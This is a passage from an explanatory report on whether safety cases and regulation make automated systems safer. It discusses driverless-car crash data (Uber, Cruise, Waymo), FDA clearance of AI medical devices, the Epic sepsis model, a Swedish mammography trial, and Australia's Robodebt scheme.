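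Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The bad one may have done harm by giving people false assurance that the aircraft was safe. But the danger had existed for decades before the military required safety cases in 2002, and nobody had dealt with it. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a safety case can be worthless, but it does little to show that the Nimrod would have been safer without one. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when properly used and recommended that the ministry keep them in a different form.

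### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, whose studies of the Therac-25 also warned against confusing reliability with safety, thinks the method itself is flawed. Her best-known objection, made in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), is that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a machine is safe will look for evidence that it is, and such an argument can be made for almost any machine, including a dangerous one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match those of Haddon-Cave, who found that safety cases tended to assume the conclusion they were meant to test.

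Leveson prefers rules that tell engineers what to do. In the email discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the maker cannot choose which evidence to give the regulator. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in the same discussion why the engineers who assess civil aircraft do not suffer badly from this bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* draws on first-hand experience of companies presenting the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no noticeable systematic difference in how assessors approached it.

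Leveson is right that a fixed process removes some of the maker's freedom to select. DO-178C, for example, does not let a company skip the tests that its program might fail. But people still make judgements within a required process, such as how severe a failure would be, and those judgements can be biased. AECL used fault-tree analysis, a recognised method, to produce a reassuring number. A fixed process also requires somebody to know in advance which steps make a machine safe. Aircraft engineers learned those steps over decades of accidents, and makers of learned programs do not yet have a comparable list.

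Ladkin and the other contributor wrote from professional experience, so their replies do not show that confirmation bias is absent. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, who support safety cases, take the danger of this bias seriously in *Safety Cases*, although they reject other criticisms, such as the idea that makers write safety cases only after development is over. A summary of Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of the bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other complaints from the literature, including a lack of guidance on what makes an argument good and the difficulty of expressing how much confidence an argument deserves.

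### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to have engineers search for defeaters. In *eliminative argumentation*, they list every reason they can think of to doubt a claim, then try to remove each one with evidence. Confidence depends on how many serious doubts they have removed, so another 3,000 crossings by people on their feet would add little to the hospital robot's case, while a few tests with a dummy on the floor would add a lot. This counters confirmation bias, as long as the people who list the doubts want to find them. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason. Following advice from two York researchers, he said the document should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not.

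Independent reviewers can raise doubts that the maker would rather avoid. Their task is hard, because the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reviewers of such long documents may check the presentation and neglect the reasoning. Reviewers also know less about the machine than the people who wrote the safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted short documents that the military would write itself, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. A mechanic who had cleaned up fuel leaks on a Nimrod might well have questioned the rating given to Hazard H73.

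Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing. They gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, a set of review rules and several safety cases from medicine, cars and computing. The models found some real weaknesses, but they also reported problems that did not exist and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still had to check the reviews. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better, but a model that only reads documents cannot find hazards by inspecting the hospital or hangar itself.

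A safety case also goes out of date, for example when the hospital moves the robot to a ward with a ramp or the maker retrains its vision system. Under UL 4600, makers should attach measurements to their claims and monitor them in service. For the robot, one measurement might be how often the bumper touches somebody the scanner missed. If the predicted rate is no more than one such contact a month and the hospital records five, the claim about detection is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe attempts to automate some of this updating by linking new field data to the claims they affect. Engineers still disagree about whether a safety case should be a model that computers can evaluate or mainly a means of explaining risks to other people.

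### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues found little research on the question, and they describe accounts of successful projects as detailed anecdotes. The main review, carried out for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews with people who use safety cases. Experiments are difficult because a company will rarely pay to assure the same machine twice by different methods, and serious accidents are too rare to give useful counts over a few years.

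Comparisons between industries are easy to misread. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates, and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, thinks this bold statement did much to win Leveson's paper attention in the American debate after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. But drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and it was dangerous before safety cases were required. Britain introduced them there because a fire on the Piper Alpha platform had killed 167 people in 1988.

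A comparison within the oil industry, however, suggests that safety cases help. The American commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both. American regulators relied mainly on detailed rules, while Britain required safety cases and Norway also made companies responsible for showing that they controlled their risks. This is better evidence than a comparison between oil and other industries, but the two regions also differed in unions, inspectors and kinds of work, any of which could explain part of the gap.

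Habli and colleagues suggest that the value of a safety case depends on how new the machine is. They hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make little difference for the braking software of an ordinary airliner, since engineers already know how such software fails. They also hypothesize that it would reduce accidents for a program that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport, because nobody has an established list of things to check. They propose testing this by following projects for five years after release, but warn that the study would be expensive and industry might not pay for it.

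## What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are better documented than most other autonomous machines. Since 2021, American companies have had to report the cars' crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The largest operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars travel without a driver, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

### The American rules

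No federal official approves a car's driving software before release. Manufacturers themselves certify that each vehicle meets federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but not how well the software drives. If a defect appears, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and few are as strict as California, which issues permits in stages.

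The equipment standards give NHTSA some control over cars built without pedals or a steering wheel, because the maker needs an exemption. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one in the summer of 2026. NHTSA is investigating Tesla, which put its Cybercabs into service in Austin without going through the exemption process. The government has since proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road.

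### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The program classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the program calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had set it to wait one second before taking emergency action, so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its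 program was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 runs.

Uber relied on a safety driver to make up for these gaps, but she was looking at her phone. The company had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked whether the remaining driver was watching the road. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

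The delay and the missing pedestrians were flaws in the design, so checking the program against its specification would not have caught them. The crash also shows that supervised driving, which staged release treats as the safe early stage, protects the public only if somebody makes sure that the supervisor is paying attention.

### Cruise's crash and its report to regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

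Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a collision of that kind. It had also lost track of the woman, although one of the car's cameras still showed her legs.

Six months earlier, Cruise had announced that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. Even if accurate, that figure could not show what the car would do with a person underneath it, because such an event is too rare to turn up in a million miles. Engineers could have found this danger only by thinking of the situation and staging it.

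Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. They planned to play a video that showed it, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to filing a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

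Kalra of RAND had warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. Uber and Cruise lost their programmes, but the industry kept growing. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, according to company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

### Waymo compared with human drivers

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, 89 percent of them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts its own crashes whoever was at fault. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these totals:

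| Crashes causing | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag to inflate in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists. On these figures, the cars have not made passengers safer by putting people outside them at greater risk.

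Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They started with 1,692 reports that all the companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, events off public roads and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. Most were trivial, because companies had to report any contact.

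The three researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. That left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. This is 68 percent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. The study is a preprint, and its method depends on the researchers' judgement, but they counted doubtful cases against the cars.

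The results differ widely between cities:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: injury crashes, 2021–2024 | IIHS: all crashes worth reporting to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −81% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −76% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −77% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | −100% | +3% |
| All areas studied | −82% | −81% | −68% |

The IIHS figures for Austin mean little because they come from two crashes, neither with a reported injury. Teoh and colleagues also had too few crashes to tell whether cyclists were safer around Waymo cars than around human drivers. Waymo cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above that of human drivers, but the margin of error runs from about 60 percent below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo's larger and later data make a big increase in danger to cyclists unlikely.

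### Disputes about the benchmark

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures by nearly half because a federal estimate suggests that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be the busiest. Teoh and colleagues use the recorded rate for the whole urban area.

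Correcting the IIHS rate for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9. Compared with that rate, Waymo's latest figure for San Francisco, 0.67, would be 64 percent lower instead of 90 percent. The comparison is rough because the two data sets cover different years. Waymo's weighting is closer to the benchmark that Koopman and Widen want, a person driving on the same roads, but it makes the size of the improvement depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen.

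A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo addresses Koopman and Widen's concern about newer safety equipment. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference in claims between Waymo and human drivers.

Both main comparisons are with average drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its results therefore do not show directly that its cars meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard, although with crash reductions of 80 percent or more, the cars could meet it even if careful drivers crash much less often than average.

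The cars are also often empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of similar severity and found that 28 percent of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66 percent of those with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags inflate in empty cars too, and that crashes that inflate airbags have fallen as much as crashes with injuries. That is good evidence that the cars crash less often.

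### What the federal data leave out

Companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other company, so there is no reliable comparison of a second operator with human drivers. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". IIHS researchers want companies to report their mileage every month, by place and by whether a person was supervising.

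Jang compares the kinds of crash the cars have, which doesn't require mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding Waymo's cars, the figure was 14, with a plausible range of 0 to 45. This is weak evidence about how the other companies' cars drive, and it doesn't show how often they crash.

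Jang also found a reason to be careful with the companies' written accounts. He used a language model to judge from them which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Teoh and colleagues relied on the companies' accounts to judge how serious each crash was and who was mainly responsible. Human readers may be harder to mislead than the model, but they cannot recover a fact that the company left out or redacted.

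### Why the miles do not settle the death rate

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in some fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

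In the areas IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most about three were fatal. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not publish a separate fatality rate.

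Waymo's comparison is also limited by the conditions it leaves out. It covers only surface streets, since the company's cars have driven few miles on motorways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. It also combines every version of the software since the service began. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that each release changes the risk an insurer covers.

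### School buses and other failures without a crash

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. American drivers must stop for a bus in this situation. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin reported 19 similar violations since the start of the school year.

Waymo updated its software on 17 November, but the district recorded at least five violations that month after the company had begun making changes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were arriving and leaving, and the company refused. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars, which in practice meant recording the software update as a recall. The district reported further violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the NTSB began its own investigation.

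None of these violations injured a child, so they do not appear in the injury figures. They matter because a car that passes a school bus may kill a child who steps out in front of it, and the cars kept making the same mistake. An earlier recall also involved a repeated mistake. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other.

Templeton expected makers to correct driverless cars quickly. Waymo did send out new software quickly, but the software did not fix the problem, and the cars kept driving near schools. The case for immediate release depends on someone stopping a harmful system soon, but here the authorities investigated while Waymo kept trying corrections. NHTSA might have acted faster if the fault had caused many deaths, but it would have needed those deaths as evidence.

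Crash figures also leave out the harm a stationary car can do. Smart Cities Dive reports that some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic when a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals. Koopman and Widen had warned of such an event. The cars mostly caused obstruction, but that can be fatal if it delays an ambulance. The US Department of Transportation has told developers that a car unable to deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

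### What Waymo knew before it removed the driver

Nearly all the evidence from driverless miles came after release. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, and its driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles there that year. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Phoenix would cause about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance.

Waymo did have other evidence. That same month, it published an account of how it decides that a version of its program is ready. Engineers analyse possible hazards, stage dangerous encounters on a track and in simulation, and test it on public roads with safety drivers. When a safety driver takes over, the engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise and count any resulting collision.

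Waymo also published results from 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven there without them. It counted 47 collisions or other contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. Human drivers would be expected to have about 12 injury crashes and 0.13 fatal crashes in 6.1 million miles. Waymo could therefore tell in advance whether its cars were much worse than people at avoiding ordinary injuries, provided the simulations were realistic. It had to rely on engineering arguments to judge the risk of deaths.

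In simulations of old fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Waymo's program avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who had started it. Much of this success follows from the setup, since a program that does not speed or drink would never start many of those crashes. In a harder test, the program took the place of the other driver and avoided 82 percent of the crashes.

Waymo also compares its cars with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating. Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that the attentive driver in its model would have hit the child at about 14. The comparison starts when the child appears, so it leaves out whether a careful driver would have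 approached the school more slowly. A safety case based only on reaction times would not account for this kind of caution.

Waymo says it completes a safety case before it releases each version. It has published the structure of the argument, but not a full case that outsiders could check against a particular release. The good results after release suggest that its judgement was sound, at least for injuries. They do not show that other companies using similar methods would judge as well, and Cruise ran its cars under the same federal rules and state permits.

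The record gives some support to each side. A rule requiring statistical proof from driverless miles would have kept Waymo off the road indefinitely and, by the company's own estimate, led to about 840 more injury crashes. Gradual expansion limited the danger while Waymo gathered evidence. But Kalra and Groves also expected wide use to make the cars steadily safer, and there is little sign of that yet. Waymo's injury rate was 80 percent below its human benchmark after 7.1 million miles and 82 percent below after 271.3 million. Harder streets and changes to the benchmark may hide some improvement.

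A good record elsewhere has not persuaded every city. In November 2026 a committee of the Washington, D.C., council rejected a bill to allow driverless taxis by 2028, although it would have limited each company to 200 cars. Waymo had tested there with safety drivers for more than two years. "D.C. cannot be a guinea pig," the mayor-elect said, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Opponents mentioned the city's motorcades and protests, and a record from Phoenix provides little evidence of how the cars would handle them. Unions also objected to the loss of jobs, which evidence of safety cannot resolve.

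### A federal safety case requirement

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would make safety cases part of federal law. It would be the first federal statute devoted to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Briceno (2026) reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that it would also override some state restrictions.

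Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require makers to routinely submit their safety cases to NHTSA or the Department of Transportation. Under such a rule, a company would have to write down its argument that the vehicle is safe, which could help investigators after a crash, but no official would have to read it before the vehicle's release.

A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket. The full committee later approved a broader vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 to 1. Consumer Reports expected that bill to become part of the law that funds American roads. But the House never voted on its road funding bill, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicts that Congress will extend the existing law instead. A new Congress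 takes over on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

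## What automated medicine and public administration have shown

American law lets a company release driving software without government approval, but makers of all except the simplest medical devices need the FDA's permission before selling them. Government agencies that automate decisions about benefits rarely need permission. If approval before release works as its supporters hope, medicine should have a better record than the other two fields. It does have the strongest single piece of evidence for any system discussed here, a trial with more than 100,000 women. But many of its AI products reached hospitals with little evidence that they help patients, and one widely used program never went to the FDA.

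### Clearance by similarity

The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78 percent of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all came through *510(k) clearance*, the route that let AECL sell the Therac-25 as equivalent to an earlier product, known as the *predicate*. A maker with a new kind of device and no predicate can instead use *De Novo*, which requires separate evidence that the device is safe and effective.

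The 510(k) rules do not require a maker to try its device on patients first. The maker of a program that looks for tumours can instead run it on stored scans whose diagnoses doctors already know, and show that it does about as well as the predicate. Such a test measures how well the program reads those scans, but not whether doctors who use it make better decisions or whether their patients live longer.

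The predicate, the older device with which a new one is compared, may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device. Suppose a regulator treats a new program as equivalent if it misses at most two more tumours in every hundred than its predicate. If the first program finds 90 in a hundred and each successor uses the whole allowance, the fifth successor finds only 80. Each one meets the rule because it is compared only with the program before it. If nobody tested the first program on patients, the whole chain lacks that evidence.

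Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked for the clinical studies behind these devices. Makers had reported a study for half of the devices by the time of approval, and said they had done none for another quarter. Most of the studies used existing records, and only 2 percent involved a randomised trial. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, and about a quarter gave results by age. Hospitals therefore often cannot tell whether a device that works well on average works badly for some of their patients.

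### What recalls show about missing evidence

A recall of a medical device, like the recall of Waymo's cars, may mean a software update rather than withdrawal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3 percent, some of them more than once. Of the 182 recalls in total, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, makers had not resolved 108 of the recalls, including 20 that were more than three years old.

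Longer testing before sale might have revealed faults that appear so soon. Lee and colleagues also found that, after accounting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (margin of error 1.6 to 4.7). They suggest that the FDA could require tests on new patients, or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

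Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, later found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study. They examined 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one. Hardware made a bigger difference, as makers had recalled 12.1 percent of the products that combined software with equipment and only 2.1 percent of those that were software alone. Ren and colleagues adjusted for differences of this kind, using a method designed to shrink weak effects. For a typical device with no other reported problems, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of a recall in the first year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one. The ranges around these two estimates overlap almost completely.

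Missing evidence may therefore lead to more recalls, but neither study proves it. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a maker recalls only faults that somebody has noticed. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more customers who report faults and more staff to investigate them. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most commonly reported problem was that people had used the device in ways its maker did not expect, which a test on stored scans cannot reveal.

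### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a program that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Epic supplied the program alongside its records software without seeking FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

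In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The program scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5, although Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the program missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics in good time to most of those 843 patients. The program identified only 183 patients whose treatment was late, about 7 percent of all the sepsis cases.

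The gap arose partly because the program used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score rose partly because somebody had made the diagnosis. This can make a program look accurate without helping anyone. Epic had also measured the program's accuracy against labels that did not come from a clinical definition of sepsis. Results varied widely between hospitals too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from outside tests ranging from 0.47, which is no better than guessing, to 0.83, which matches Epic's claim.

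Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own patients and uses an internationally agreed definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version sent the alerts while the first ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients:

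| Results at the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The second version is clearly better, although at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop in the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The program also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour, before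 the blood count was available.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths. They also note that their figures may be biased, because their definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, and an alert may prompt doctors to order both. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small.

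In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. No authority had approved it, so there was no approval to revoke, and each organisation had to decide for itself whether to switch.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one that used an AI program. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

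Random assignment avoids the kind of dispute that surrounds Waymo's human benchmark. It gave the two groups much the same mix of ages and risks, so any large difference in results must come from how the hospitals read the scans.

The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) presented the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program (82 women) and 1.76 without it (93 women), according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

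If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 11 or more interval cancers about four times in ten, so the 12 percent cut in AusDoc's headline may not reflect a real difference. The figures fit anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the new method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent, and they did. The trial therefore shows that reading with the program is not much worse than reading by two radiologists, and leaves open whether it may be better.

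Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that an AI program helped radiologists find 29 percent more cancers while cutting their reading work by 44 percent. With or without the program, 98.5 percent of healthy women correctly received a clear result, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Screening found 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it, but finding those 76 extra cancers led to only 11 fewer diagnoses in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have grown and caused harm later, and screening is meant to catch such cancers early. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Longer follow-up could show how many there were of each kind.

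The trial also took almost five years. The researchers began recruiting in April 2021 and had to follow women for two years after screening before they could know the main result. Few makers would choose to wait that long, and by the end they might be selling a newer version of the program than the one tested. An early safety analysis reduced the risk to the women taking part, and public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the work. The result comes from one program in one country's screening service. Gommers told AJMC, a medical publisher, that the result could justify using AI to relieve overworked radiologists. It does not support removing them, because a radiologist read every scan.

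### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find and recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Murphy (2021) describes the system in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement with the victims. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The system took the person's income from tax records, which covered a longer period, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported, the system treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment.

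Suppose a woman earns $1,200 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows $15,600 for the year, an average of $600 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the system calculates that the government overpaid her $225 in each of the 13 fortnights. It then bills her $2,925, although she owes nothing.

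People could answer a Robodebt demand with proof of what they had earned. But according to extracts from the later inquiry's report, reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, they could need records up to five years old that nobody had told them to keep. Robodebt thus put the burden of proof on the people accused, while supporters of approval before release would have put it on the government, which had built the system and stood to gain from it.

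The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each, and recovered about $751 million. During the case, it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averages alone. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought its weakness should have been obvious, since many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who later gave expert evidence, had warned about averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes him as saying he thought "they can't possibly have done that" at the time.

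A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this finding in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a joint statement with other ministers. The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

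The government's own lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not comply with the law. Tribunals later repeatedly rejected debts based on averages, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, which would let other claimants and their lawyers use them. It also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether the law would have to change first.

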